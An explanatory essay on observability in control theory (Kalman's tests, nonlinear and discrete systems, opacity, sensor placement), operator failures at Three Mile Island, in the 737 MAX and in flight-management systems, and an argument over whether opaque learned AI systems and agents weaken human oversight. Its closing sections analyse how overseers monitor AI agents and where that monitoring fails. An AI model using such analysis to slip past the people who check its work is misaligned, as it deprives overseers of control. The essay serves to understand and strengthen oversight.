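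An overseer of the growing pair needs both another sensor and another input. Suppose an engineer installs a sensor that shows the difference between the units once it exceeds 0.1. The sensor will show the problem at step 12, but the overseer can't correct it because the existing input still acts on both units equally. If the engineer then adds an input that changes the difference, the strength of that input matters, and the rank test ignores strength. Kalman notes that inputs with a maximum size can bring a growing part back to zero only from within a limited region.

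Suppose the new input can change the difference by at most 1 per step. If the overseer starts correcting at step 18, the difference is about 1.48. It would grow to 2.22, but the input reduces that to 1.22, and further corrections bring it to zero. If she starts at step 19, the difference is already 2.22. It grows to 3.33, the input reduces that to 2.33, and the difference keeps growing at every step despite her corrections. She therefore has six steps after the sensor's first warning to act.

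### Acting on an estimate

When a system is both controllable and observable, an engineer can design the two halves of its controller separately. She chooses a push rule as if the state were known, chooses an observer to estimate the state, and applies the rule to the estimate. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, builds controllers in these two stages, starting with the observer. The *separation principle* is the theorem that the combination is stable if each half is stable on its own. Stabilizability and detectability, which are weaker than controllability and observability, are enough to design a stable controller this way.

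The cart with a motor and a position sensor shows how this works. The observer has gains of 2 and 1, and its copy of the model now includes the motor's pushes:

| Step | True position and speed | Estimated position and speed | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5, 2 | 6, 3 | −12 |
| 2 | 7, −10 | 7, −10 | 13 |
| 3 | −3, 3 | −3, 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The observer takes two steps to find the state, and the push rule then takes two more to bring it to zero. If the state had been known from the start, the cart would have stopped after two steps, with smaller pushes. The separation principle guarantees that the controller will eventually succeed, but the early pushes can be badly wrong.

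KTH proves the principle by rewriting the equations in terms of the state and the estimation error. The error equation contains neither the state nor the control law, so the controller and the estimator each keep their designed rate of decay.

This requires the observer's model to match the machine. Suppose the motor is 20 per cent weaker than the model assumes. The push rule would still bring the cart to rest if it used the true position and speed, but when it uses the estimate, the cart swings back and forth, and the swings eventually grow by about 7 per cent per step. The pushes now cause errors in the estimate, which cause more wrong pushes. Gentler settings tolerate the fault better. With observer gains of 1 and 0.25 and a push equal to −0.25 × position − speed, the cart with the weak motor comes to rest.

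The principle also fails for many nonlinear systems, in which the inputs can affect how much can be learned from the outputs. A known push on the cart does not have this effect, but the heater in the water tank does, because the volume can be inferred from the thermometer only when the heater warms the water. An operator who leaves the heater off to save energy also loses information about the water level.

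## Observability in nonlinear, discrete and very large systems

Kalman's rank test works for linear systems with known matrices. Most machines are not linear, and some, such as locks and computers, jump between separate states. A power grid or a living cell has too many variables for anyone to measure them all. The basic idea still applies to all of these systems, because nobody can distinguish two states that always produce the same outputs. But inputs matter more, and the tests are weaker or harder to carry out.

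### Nonlinear systems

A current of 3 amperes through a 1-ohm resistor produces 9 watts of heat, because the power in watts is the square of the current in amperes. The same current in the opposite direction, written as −3 amperes, also produces 9 watts. Someone who measures only the heat can work out the size of a steady current but not its direction, however long she measures.

Suppose she adds 1 ampere in the positive direction and measures again. If the power rises to 16 watts, the current was 3 amperes and is now 4. If it falls to 4 watts, the current was −3 amperes and is now −2. If the original current is x, the output changes by (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1, which is 7 when x is 3 and −5 when x is −3.

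In a linear system, a known push can't help in this way, because it changes the readings by the same amount whatever the starting state. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, call two states *indistinguishable* if every permitted input produces the same outputs from both, and call a system observable if no two of its states are indistinguishable. A system can therefore be observable even if some inputs, or no input at all, produce the same outputs from certain states. An overseer who may only watch such a system can learn less than one who may also intervene.

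The push must be large enough to show up in the readings. Adding 0.01 amperes gives about 9.06 watts if the current was 3 and 8.94 if it was −3, and a meter that can be wrong by 0.1 watts will not reliably separate the two. The overseer must also know what the push was. If someone wired the extra source backwards, a current of −3 becomes −4, the meter shows 16 watts, and she wrongly concludes that the current was 3.

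Some states may remain indistinguishable even when every input is available. In an example from Hermann and Krener, the state is an angle that the input can increase or decrease, and the outputs are the angle's sine and cosine. This is like turning a shaft and watching a mark on its rim. A small turn moves the mark, but a full turn returns it to where it started, and no later input will reveal the extra turn.

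Hermann and Krener call a system *locally weakly observable* if, roughly, one can immediately distinguish each state from its neighbours. They also give a rank test for this property, which for a linear system is Kalman's test. The engineer takes the outputs, their rates of change under each constant input, the rates of change of those rates, and so on. She then calculates the *gradient* of each quantity, a row of numbers that gives its response to a small change in each state variable. If the gradients at some state include as many independent rows as there are state variables, the system is locally weakly observable there.

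For the resistor, suppose the input u is the rate at which the current x changes. The output x² has the gradient 2x, which is zero when no current flows, and near that point a small positive current gives the same output as an equal negative one. But the output's rate of change is 2xu, and its gradient, 2u, is nonzero whenever the input is. The resistor therefore passes the test everywhere. The shaft also passes, but a full turn remains invisible because the test guarantees only local observability.

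One remedy for the shaft is to treat angles that differ by full turns as the same state. This loses nothing if only the position of the mark matters. But if a cable twists a little further with every turn, the number of turns determines when it will break. Hermann and Krener note that states can be indistinguishable because the model leaves out real inputs or outputs, and that the modeller must then add them. Here, the added output could be the reading from a turn counter.

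### Machines with separate states

The American mathematician Edward Moore studied the discrete case in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), four years before Kalman's Moscow paper. (A Gedanken-experiment is a thought experiment.) A *sequential machine* has a finite number of states. Each input moves it to a new state, and its output depends on its current state. Moore first considered an experimenter who has the machine's complete table of rules but doesn't know which state it is in.

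The following machine has four states, two buttons and a lamp:

| State | Lamp | State after the left button | State after the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

If the lamp is off, the machine is in A, B or C. The left button distinguishes A from B, because it turns the lamp on from A but not from B. The right button distinguishes A from C, and either button distinguishes B from C. So for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no single experiment can always determine the starting state. Pressing the left button first sends both A and C to D, and no later test can show which of the two it was. Pressing the right button first makes A and B indistinguishable in the same way.

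If the experimenter had two copies of the machine in the same state, she could press a different button on each. One lamp would be on and the other off for A, both would be off for B, and both would be on for C. With only one copy, her first test can destroy the information she would need for a second. Ashby's mine, which explodes when someone examines it, is an extreme case.

The present state is easier to find. After one press of the left button, the machine is in D if the lamp is on and in A if it is off. Moore proved that if every two states of an n-state machine are distinguishable, some experiment of at most n(n−1)/2 inputs determines the state the machine ends in. The bound for four states is six inputs, but here one is enough. Someone can know the present state without being able to recover the earlier one, as with the whiteboard that a cleaner wipes every night.

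### Opacity

Sometimes the designer wants to keep a fact hidden. A *discrete-event system* is one that engineers describe by its sequences of events, such as doors opening or messages arriving. A secret about such a system is *opaque* to an outsider if, for every run in which the secret is true, the system has another possible run in which it is false and the outsider sees the same events.

For example, a dentist and an addiction clinic share a street entrance, and an observer across the road can see only when people enter and leave. The secret, that someone visited the clinic, is opaque if every clinic visit could have the same times as some visit to the dentist. If the dentist closes at six and the clinic at eight, a person who arrives after seven must have gone to the clinic. That one possibility means the secret is not opaque, even though the observer can't tell where a midday visitor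 went.

Opacity in this sense does not account for probability. If 99 of every 100 midday visitors go to the clinic, a midday visit could still be a trip to the dentist, but an outsider who guesses "clinic" will usually be right.

An overseer who has to detect every fault needs more than a system that is not opaque. Engineers call a fault *diagnosable* if, within a limited number of further events, every run that contains it produces a record that no fault-free run could produce. If a clinic visit counts as the fault, the shared entrance is neither opaque nor diagnosable, because an observer can recognise evening visits but not midday ones.

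### Sensors for large networks

For a system with thousands of variables, an engineer often doesn't know the coefficients that the rank test requires. In *Through a sensor, clearly* (2013), the network scientist Yang-Yu Liu described this as the main difficulty. *Structural observability* avoids it because it depends only on which variables affect which others, not on the sizes of the coefficients.

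The engineer draws a point for each state variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Every point needs a path of arrows to some sensor. In a chain where A affects B and B affects C, a sensor on C can carry information about all three, but a sensor on A reveals nothing about the other two. If the variables form a loop, a sensor on any one of them meets this requirement.

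A second condition rules out *dilations*, where several variables act on too few others for their effects to be separated. For instance, if two variables last only one step and affect the rest of the system only through their sum, their separate values cannot be recovered from that sum. Dilations do not occur if every variable's present value directly affects its own next value, as in many physical networks.

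Liu, Slotine and Barabási used such diagrams to choose sensors for nonlinear systems, including networks of chemical reactions (*Observability of complex systems*, 2013). They found that measuring about 10 per cent of the human body's roughly 2,700 metabolites, the substances that its chemical reactions use and produce, would be enough to calculate the levels of all of them (*Super nodes dominate network behavior*, Physics Today, 2013). This figure comes from the structure of the reaction network, so it gives the number of sensors needed in principle, not the accuracy that a laboratory would achieve.

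A linear network that passes the structural test is observable for almost all values of its coefficients. Kalman's pair of identical units is an exception. The diagram is the same whether both units keep half their values or one keeps half and the other a quarter, but the pair is unobservable when the rates are equal. Random coefficients would be unlikely to match exactly, but engineers often install identical parts on purpose.

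The test can also give wrong results for nonlinear systems. *A nonlinear graph-based theory for dynamical network observability* (2018) objects that the diagrams treat the dependences between variables as constant, although nonlinearity is one of the main causes of lost observability. In the resistor's diagram, the arrow from the current to the heat correctly shows that the current affects the heat, but not that squaring the current removes its sign.

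A structural test also does not measure how strongly each variable affects the sensors. If each variable in a chain passes on a tenth of a change to the next, a change six links away from the sensor reaches it at a millionth of its original size. *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* therefore distinguishes the yes-or-no property from *dynamical observability*, which compares how well different choices of sensor work in practice. An overseer may need many more sensors than the smallest set that passes the structural test.

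### A few facts instead of the whole state

An overseer rarely needs every variable. *Functional observability* is the property that the outputs determine one chosen quantity, or a few, even if they do not determine the whole state. Kalman's observable costate is the case of a single quantity. The chosen quantities form the rows of a matrix F, and the test is whether adding these rows to the observability matrix leaves its rank unchanged:

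rank [O; F] = rank O

Here O is the stacked matrix from Kalman's test. For the cart whose position sensor has an unknown offset, the rows of O are [1 0 1], [1 1 1] and [1 2 1], and the rank is 2. Speed corresponds to the row [0 1 0], which is the second row minus the first. Adding it to O leaves the rank at 2, so speed is functionally observable. Position corresponds to [1 0 0], which raises the rank to 3 when added to O, so position is not functionally observable.

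In *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022), Montanari, Duan and colleagues turned this into a test on diagrams. The test requires only the target variables to have a path to a sensor and to avoid the smallest dilations. In the metabolic networks they analysed, determining the whole state required sensors on 8 to 16 per cent of the metabolites. When they picked 1 per cent of the metabolites at random as targets, sensors on 0.17 to 0.24 per cent of the variables were enough. In a network of 2,700 metabolites, that would mean about 27 targets and five or six sensors, compared with 216 to 432 for the whole state.

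A functional observer also needs less calculation than a full observer, although it usually has to estimate some other variables along with the target. In one ten-variable example with two sensors, a full observer estimates the eight unmeasured variables, while a functional observer estimates only the target and one other. Removing one sensor leaves the target observable but increases the calculation, because the functional observer must then estimate seven variables.

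Montanari and colleagues also show that estimating a few variables and steering a few variables are not dual problems, and that estimation requires the stronger condition. An operator can steer one variable without controlling the others, but to estimate it, they have to separate its effect on the readings from the effects of the others. For example, the cart's position and its faulty sensor's offset both affect every reading, so the readings alone can't determine the position.

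Their simulation of a power grid is close to a real oversight task. The grid had 118 *buses* (connection points) and 226 state variables, with sensors at 18 of the buses. After a small disturbance, an attacker replaced one sensor's data with data copied from a neighbouring point. The researchers built 100 functional observers, each of which used a random half of the sensors to estimate what the attacked sensor should have shown. After about a quarter of a second, the estimates differed enough from the false data for reliable detection. Designing these observers took up to a hundred times less computing time than designing full ones.

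This detector only had to check one reading against others, not reconstruct the whole grid. Its observers use a linear model of the grid near its normal operating point, so engineers must redesign them if a large disturbance moves the grid to a different operating point. The check also requires sensors whose readings overlap, which the cart lacked because it had only one position sensor.

Functional observability suits oversight because it lets an overseer check a few facts without knowing the system's full state. But somebody must choose those facts in advance, and an observer that tracks the water level in a tank will not detect a gas leak from the burner next to it. Narrowing the task also does not help if the important quantity is in the hidden part of the system, like the growing difference between Kalman's two units.

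### When the model is also unknown

These methods for finding a state all assume that the rules of the system are known, at least in outline. *Identifiability* is about whether the rules themselves can be determined from the system's inputs and outputs. An unknown coefficient is identifiable if, for any two of its possible values, some available input would produce different outputs.

The person with the thermometer could work out that the water tank held five litres because she knew the heater's power. Without knowing the power, she couldn't distinguish this tank from one with ten litres and a 4.2-kilowatt heater, which would give the same readings. From further heating, she could learn only the ratio of power to volume. If someone switched the heater off at 46 °C and poured in a litre of water at 10 °C, five litres would cool to 40 °C and ten litres to about 42.7 °C. With this second kind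 of input, she could determine the volume and then calculate the power from the earlier readings.

An engineer can treat an unknown constant, such as the cart's sensor offset, as an extra state variable that never changes and estimate it along with the rest of the state. This often makes a linear problem nonlinear, because an unknown coefficient multiplies an unknown state variable. Kalman proved that even in the linear case, a complete record of inputs and outputs does not determine which state variables to use. The cart's record fits a description using position and speed just as well as one using speed and the position ten steps from now.

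Moore showed that discrete machines can be hard to identify, because for any experiment on one machine, there is a different machine that would have given the same results. Suppose a box has ten numbered keys and a lamp that has stayed off through a thousand key presses. The keys may do nothing, or the lamp may light after the right six-digit code. The experimenter can find out by trying all million codes if she knows that any code has six digits, but if a code could have any length, no number of failed attempts will rule one out.

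Moore also proved that an experimenter can identify a machine if she knows an upper limit on its number of states, all its states are distinguishable, and it can get from any state to any other. But the number of inputs required can grow exponentially with the number of states, as it does for combination locks.

A *learned system* is one whose rules come from fitting data, and an outsider may know neither its model nor its state. Suppose a learned controller replaces the thermostat on the water tank, and one night it switches the heater off at 52 °C instead of the usual 60 °C. Its model may contain a rule that lowers the limit at night, or its state may include a value stored the day before, when the tank was nearly empty. With an ordinary thermostat, an engineer could look up the rule and then work out the state. With the learned controller, she has to infer both from the same record, and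 a mistake about one leads to a mistake about the other.

An overseer who has the controller's weights and stored values can read every number but may not know what the numbers represent. If she can observe only the controller's inputs and outputs, she cannot recover all of these numbers, even in principle. For example, if a unit replaces negative values with zero, doubling its incoming weights doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. The original and rescaled networks behave identically for every input, so she does not need to tell them apart. She still needs to know whether the controller will ever heat an empty tank, and she can test for that directly only in the situations she thinks to try.

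## Operators who could not tell what the machine was doing

Researchers who study how people work with machines use "observability" more loosely than Kalman did. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that designers must from the start make automation *observable*, so that its users can see what it is doing and will do next, and *directable*, so that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to intervene.

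The pair resembles Kalman's observability and controllability, but those depend only on the machine, its sensors and its inputs. The rank test assumes that whoever does the calculation uses every reading and knows the correct rules. An operator can look at only a few displays at a time, and her model of the machine is what she remembers from training and experience. If the cart's position appears for a second at a time on a screen behind her, she doesn't know where the cart is, even though it is completely observable in Kalman's sense.

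Christoffersen and Woods also ask for more than controllability, which requires only that some sequence of inputs can bring the system to the desired state. A control that takes two minutes to find in a menu satisfies Kalman's definition but may be useless in an emergency.

Engineers who run large software services use "observability" for tools that record what their programs are doing. Surfing Complexity's *Why you can’t buy an observability solution off the shelf* (2023) points out that every such tool has an implicit model of the system and another of how its users perceive and think. Kalman's matrices are a model of the system, but his theory has no model of a user because his observer is a calculation that uses every reading.

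### Three Mile Island

Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, some pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor then shut down as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and water began to drain out of the circuit. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and without water the core overheats, so the operators needed to know how much water was left around the core.

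The control room had an indicator light for this valve. According to the Kemeny Commission's official inquiry, *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. In Kalman's terms, the light displayed an input, so operators could not tell from it whether the valve had closed.

Other instruments indicated that the valve was open. The pressure kept falling, and the pipe below the valve reached 285 °F; one of the plant's procedures listed 200 °F as a sign of an open valve. Meanwhile, the water level rose in the pressurizer, a tank whose level the operators used to judge how full the circuit was.

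The operators concluded from the light that the valve had closed. They thought the pipe was hot from leftover heat, and a small leak had often kept it near 200 °F before the accident. They took the rising level to mean that the circuit held too much water, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. But within six minutes, water in the reactor was turning to steam, and the bubbles pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, so the level kept rising while the total amount of water fell. The level gauge was accurate, but a high level no longer meant that the circuit held plenty of water.

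So the operators cut the emergency pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core stood above the water for long periods, and temperatures in its upper part may have passed 4,000 °F. The leak stopped after 2 hours and 22 minutes, when the operators closed a backup valve. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency pumps at full flow, the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

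Someone with the right model of the system could probably have worked out from the readings whether the relief valve was open. A pipe cools once steam stops flowing through it, so leftover heat could not explain a high temperature for long. Closing the backup valve early would have been a test as well as a remedy. When the operators did close it, the pressure began to rise, which would have been unlikely if the relief valve had already been shut.

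Some engineers already had that model. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. Again the level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. The incident had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and the backup valve was shut after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote in an internal memorandum that the core would quite possibly have been uncovered if the reactor had been at full power. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

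### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, needed to know that software called MCAS was acting on a false reading. MCAS pushes the aircraft's nose down when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, appears too high. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Associated Press, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which gave wrong information.

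The aircraft had two such sensors. According to flight recorder data in a presentation published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute, their readings already differed by 21 degrees while the aircraft was accelerating along the runway. When the nose wheel left the ground, the control column began to shake, which warns pilots that the wing is about to lose lift. An alert for disagreement between the sensors was not working, and AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* lists activating it among the investigators' recommendations.

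The pilots could hardly have inferred that MCAS was responsible, because their manuals and training did not mention it. The Indonesian report, quoted in The Independent, found that this omission made it difficult for them to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedure. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* quotes the report as describing events that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve".

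The captain kept the aircraft flying for a while. The cockpit recording ended 11 minutes and 38 seconds after take-off, based on times given in AirInsight (2019), and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again acted on a false reading in a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

The operators at Three Mile Island knew about the relief valve but were wrong about its position. The Lion Air pilots did not know that their aircraft had the MCAS software, so they could not have identified it from the instruments, however closely they watched them. They might still have found an action that worked. When the same aircraft malfunctioned the day before, a third pilot, travelling as a passenger on the flight deck, helped the crew deal with it.

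Besides the missing information, the investigators blamed the design and the maintenance, including a second-hand sensor that nobody had tested properly before installing it. With a working sensor, the flight would probably have been uneventful even though the pilots knew nothing about MCAS. With only a disagreement alert, the pilots would have known that one of the two sensors was wrong, but not which one it was or that software was acting on its readings.

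### Mode confusion

MCAS was an extreme case, since pilots normally know that a system exists but have trouble keeping track of what it is doing. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied this problem in the *flight management system*, the computer that can steer an airliner along a route the pilots enter. It has many *modes*, settings that determine how it responds to a command or a change in flight. A mode is a state variable, so the same input can have different effects in different modes, as in Moore's machine with two buttons. The system also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude or approaches an unsafe speed.

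Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. About 45 per cent of the 135 who replied agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes the pilots had not commanded. In a typical case, a pilot sets the aircraft to climb at a fixed rate, the speed drifts out of its permitted range, and the computer switches to a mode that controls the climb differently.

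One crew watched their aircraft fly past the point where it should have begun its descent. Air traffic control had earlier told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and they had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. The entry that explained all of this was on a page of the computer's display, but the crew had to think to look there.

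Only about 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more inclined to answer. Sarter and Woods therefore also tested 20 pilots individually in a simulator. Each flew a one-hour flight with built-in problems and questions. Fourteen had experience of flying the aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route.

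The pilots did much worse in the unusual situations. Just before take-off, the instructor asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the automatic throttle drives the engines towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, they will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 didn't mention disconnecting it. When the instructor asked about it directly, three realised what they had missed, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. The pilots were only describing a procedure, so the result doesn't show how many would have failed to stop a real aircraft, but most did not know what the automatic throttle would do.

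Later, the experimenters switched off the simulated radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The failure was observable in Kalman's sense, because it changed the display, but people notice a new signal more easily than a missing one.

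The pilots also had difficulty directing the system. A pilot might have to leave the automatic approach mode at once to avoid another aircraft, but when asked how to do so, only three of the 20 could name all three methods, and seven knew none.

The simulator revealed more problems, and more serious ones, than the pilots' questionnaire answers had suggested. Sarter and Woods think many pilots were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge because routine flights seldom exposed those gaps. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

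### The ironies of automation

A decade earlier, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had explained why such gaps are likely. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Handling a failure is harder than ordinary operation, and she has less practice than when she ran the plant by hand.

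Skills fade without use. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only watched the plant for a long time may perform like a beginner. When the plant then behaves oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the machine is faulty or they misjudged their correction.

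A new arrival also does not know the plant's present condition. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this. Her first estimate is poor, like that of the observer that starts from a wrong guess about the cart, so her early actions may be badly wrong.

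Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance from 1950, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the display, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Asking the operator to write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

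Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a ten-litre water tank has a leak that grows by one litre a minute every hour, and an automatic valve keeps the level constant by adding up to five litres a minute. The level holds steady for five hours, until the valve is fully open. The leak keeps growing, and the tank is empty about 35 minutes later. An operator watching only the level would have no warning until the last half hour, even though the valve had been opening further every hour. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system also monitor unusual movements like the valve's, and that it fail obviously.

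Bainbridge's short paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Some of its claims probably do not hold for every plant. As she points out, operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The problem is greatest where the automation hardly ever fails, and she concludes that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. To maintain manual skills, she suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that is impossible, practice on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach the plant's basic behaviour, but operators can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a highly realistic one. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), reports that simulators took up only 5 per cent of training time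 at Three Mile Island.

### Adding more instruments

Adding instruments, the obvious response to these cases, can make it harder for operators to tell what a machine is doing, because every display competes with the others for attention. In Kalman's theory, by contrast, an extra sensor never reduces observability, because adding a row to a matrix never lowers its rank.

The vertical panels at Three Mile Island held 1,900 displays. Looking at each for one second would take almost 32 minutes. Malone and colleagues found that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of them, and that the operators had made 800 changes to equipment labels because the labelling was poor.

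More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Reading 100 alarms at five seconds each would take over eight minutes, but the operators began cutting back the emergency water after about four and a half. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Craig Faust, an operator on duty, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were lit even on ordinary days, so a lit alarm did not necessarily mean that something new had gone wrong.

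Yet Malone and colleagues concluded that some critical quantities had no display, while the operators had to cope with information they did not need. Several gauges went off scale because they were not designed to measure accident conditions. A light connected to the relief valve itself would have been more useful than most of the 1,900 instruments already there.

The reply is therefore true of some instruments but not of instruments in general. Operators can use something closer to functional observability, in which the readings determine a few chosen quantities. The designers have to choose those quantities by working out what operators will need to know when something goes wrong. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had never systematically checked how well the control room would work in a serious accident. Its engineers had recognised the danger of too many alarms but did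 not solve the problem.

A computer can sort the alarms correctly by importance only if its model of the plant is right. A program that treated the signal to close the relief valve as proof that the valve was closed would have made the same mistake as the operators, and might have put the hot pipe at the bottom of the list.

### Software and AI agents

Software services depend heavily on automation that restarts failed programs or spreads work among computers. Nash (2024) searched a collection of more than 10,000 reports of software incidents for terms connected with automation, and narrowed 459 matches to 189 incidents for closer study. People had to step in to resolve 75 per cent of the incidents that involved automation, and sometimes the automation had made matters worse.

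When automation fixes a fault by itself, there may be no incident to report, so the collection will tend to leave out automation's successes. The figure therefore does not mean that automation fails three times out of four. But Nash's result fits Bainbridge's account, in which people are left with the cases that the automation could not handle or had made more complicated.

The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that use AI models to do office work while a person monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong. The essay has no measurements, so it doesn't establish how well people do this job. But the job has the features Bainbridge worried about, especially if the agent usually succeeds and works faster than the person can read.

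Bainbridge held that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the operator must check the details, Bainbridge wrote, the computer has to use methods and work at a rate that a person can follow, even when those methods are less efficient. For an agent that writes software, that could mean making smaller changes and pausing for review after each, which would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

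## The argument that opaque systems weaken oversight

Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS did, and the trouble was that this knowledge did not reach the pilots. With a learned system, whose rules come from fitting data, there may be nobody who has the knowledge. With a closed system, whose owner withholds its code, model or internal records, somebody has it but need not share it. The argument that both kinds of system weaken oversight has four premises and a conclusion:

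1. To correct a system in time, an overseer must know certain facts about its present state, and not only its past results.
2. She must infer these facts from the system's outputs, using a model of the system.
3. Learned systems have no model in terms that people understand.
4. Closed systems withhold both their outputs and their model.
5. So oversight weakens as learned and closed systems replace systems that people could read.

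Premise 1 is too strong. An overseer who suspects a fault in the water tank's heater can switch it off without knowing the water level, because this is safe whether the tank is full or empty. She needs to know the state when the right action depends on it. At Three Mile Island, cutting the emergency pumps would have made sense if the cooling circuit had been too full, but it was losing water. An overseer can also rely on past results if mistakes are small, visible and easy to reverse. If a spam filter hides a friend's email, for example, the user can move it back to the inbox.

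The model in premise 2 can be partial, as functional observability allows. It only has to connect the readings to the few facts the overseer needs.

### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) gives the best-known account of why people cannot follow algorithms. In a passage quoted in *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, she calls algorithms opaque when a person who receives a decision rarely has "any concrete sense of how or why" it came from the inputs. Burrell attributes this opacity to secrecy by companies and states, to a lack of technical expertise among the people affected, and to the scale and workings of learned models.

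Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on loans, and it turns an applicant down. If the bank keeps the program secret, she cannot find out why, but a court could order the bank to disclose it. If the bank publishes the code and she cannot read it, she can ask a programmer. But if the decision depends on a million weights set during training, the programmer can read all the code and weights and still be unable to tell her why.

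Secrecy therefore supports premise 4, and the scale of learned models supports premise 3. Lack of expertise supports neither, since an overseer can lack expertise in any machine. It is relevant to premise 2, because a model helps an overseer only if she knows it, but training can often provide the missing expertise.

### Steps that nobody can check

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a more general definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. Like Ashby's black box, the definition is relative to a person, but Humphreys holds that most simulations are essentially opaque to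 everyone because the computations are too fast and too complex for any group of people to reproduce.

Learned systems fit this description. Suppose a network performs a billion multiplications to produce one token. Someone who checked one per second without stopping would need almost 32 years.

This supports premise 3 less than it seems to. After 32 years, the checker would have confirmed only that the computer multiplied correctly, which she had little reason to doubt. Beisbart (*Opacity thought through*, 2021) objects that Humphreys leaves it unclear which elements are relevant. If they are large steps, such as the result for each moment in a simulation, a scientist can know them, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every one matters.

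Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By this measure, a method can take many steps without being very opaque. A program that averages a billion incomes also takes about a billion steps, but anyone who knows what an average is can understand the result. The definition also allows comparisons between methods, which the argument needs because its conclusion compares new systems with the ones they replace.

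Humphreys quotes an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg that is closer to the overseer's difficulty. Weinberg wrote that even if a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, the result would be "a mountain of computer tape". He asked how anyone would recognise in it the properties that interest people, such as turbulence and temperature. The tape would be complete, but a person reading it would not know where to look.

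### The fully readable network

The hardest case for premise 3 is a neural network whose weights and activations are all open to inspection. In Kalman's terms, such a network is perfectly observable. Each reading is the state itself, so the matrix C is the identity matrix, whose rank is n, and no second reading is needed. Kalman's test assumes a linear system, which a network is not, but there is nothing left to infer when every number is visible. The weights also provide an exact model of how each activation follows from the others. This supports the claim in *On the opacity of deep neural networks* that "in a sense, DNNs are not opaque at all".

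An overseer may be unable to answer any of her questions about this machine, even though she has its state and an exact model of it. If those were all she needed, it would be one of the easiest machines to oversee.

Suppose a learned controller for the water tank has two activations, a and b, and its estimate of the amount of water, in litres, is 4a − 2b. An engineer who knows this formula can work out that the estimate is 10 litres when a is 3 and b is 1, and that it falls to 5 when they change to 2 and 1.5. An engineer who doesn't know the formula can see the same activations but learns nothing from them about the water.

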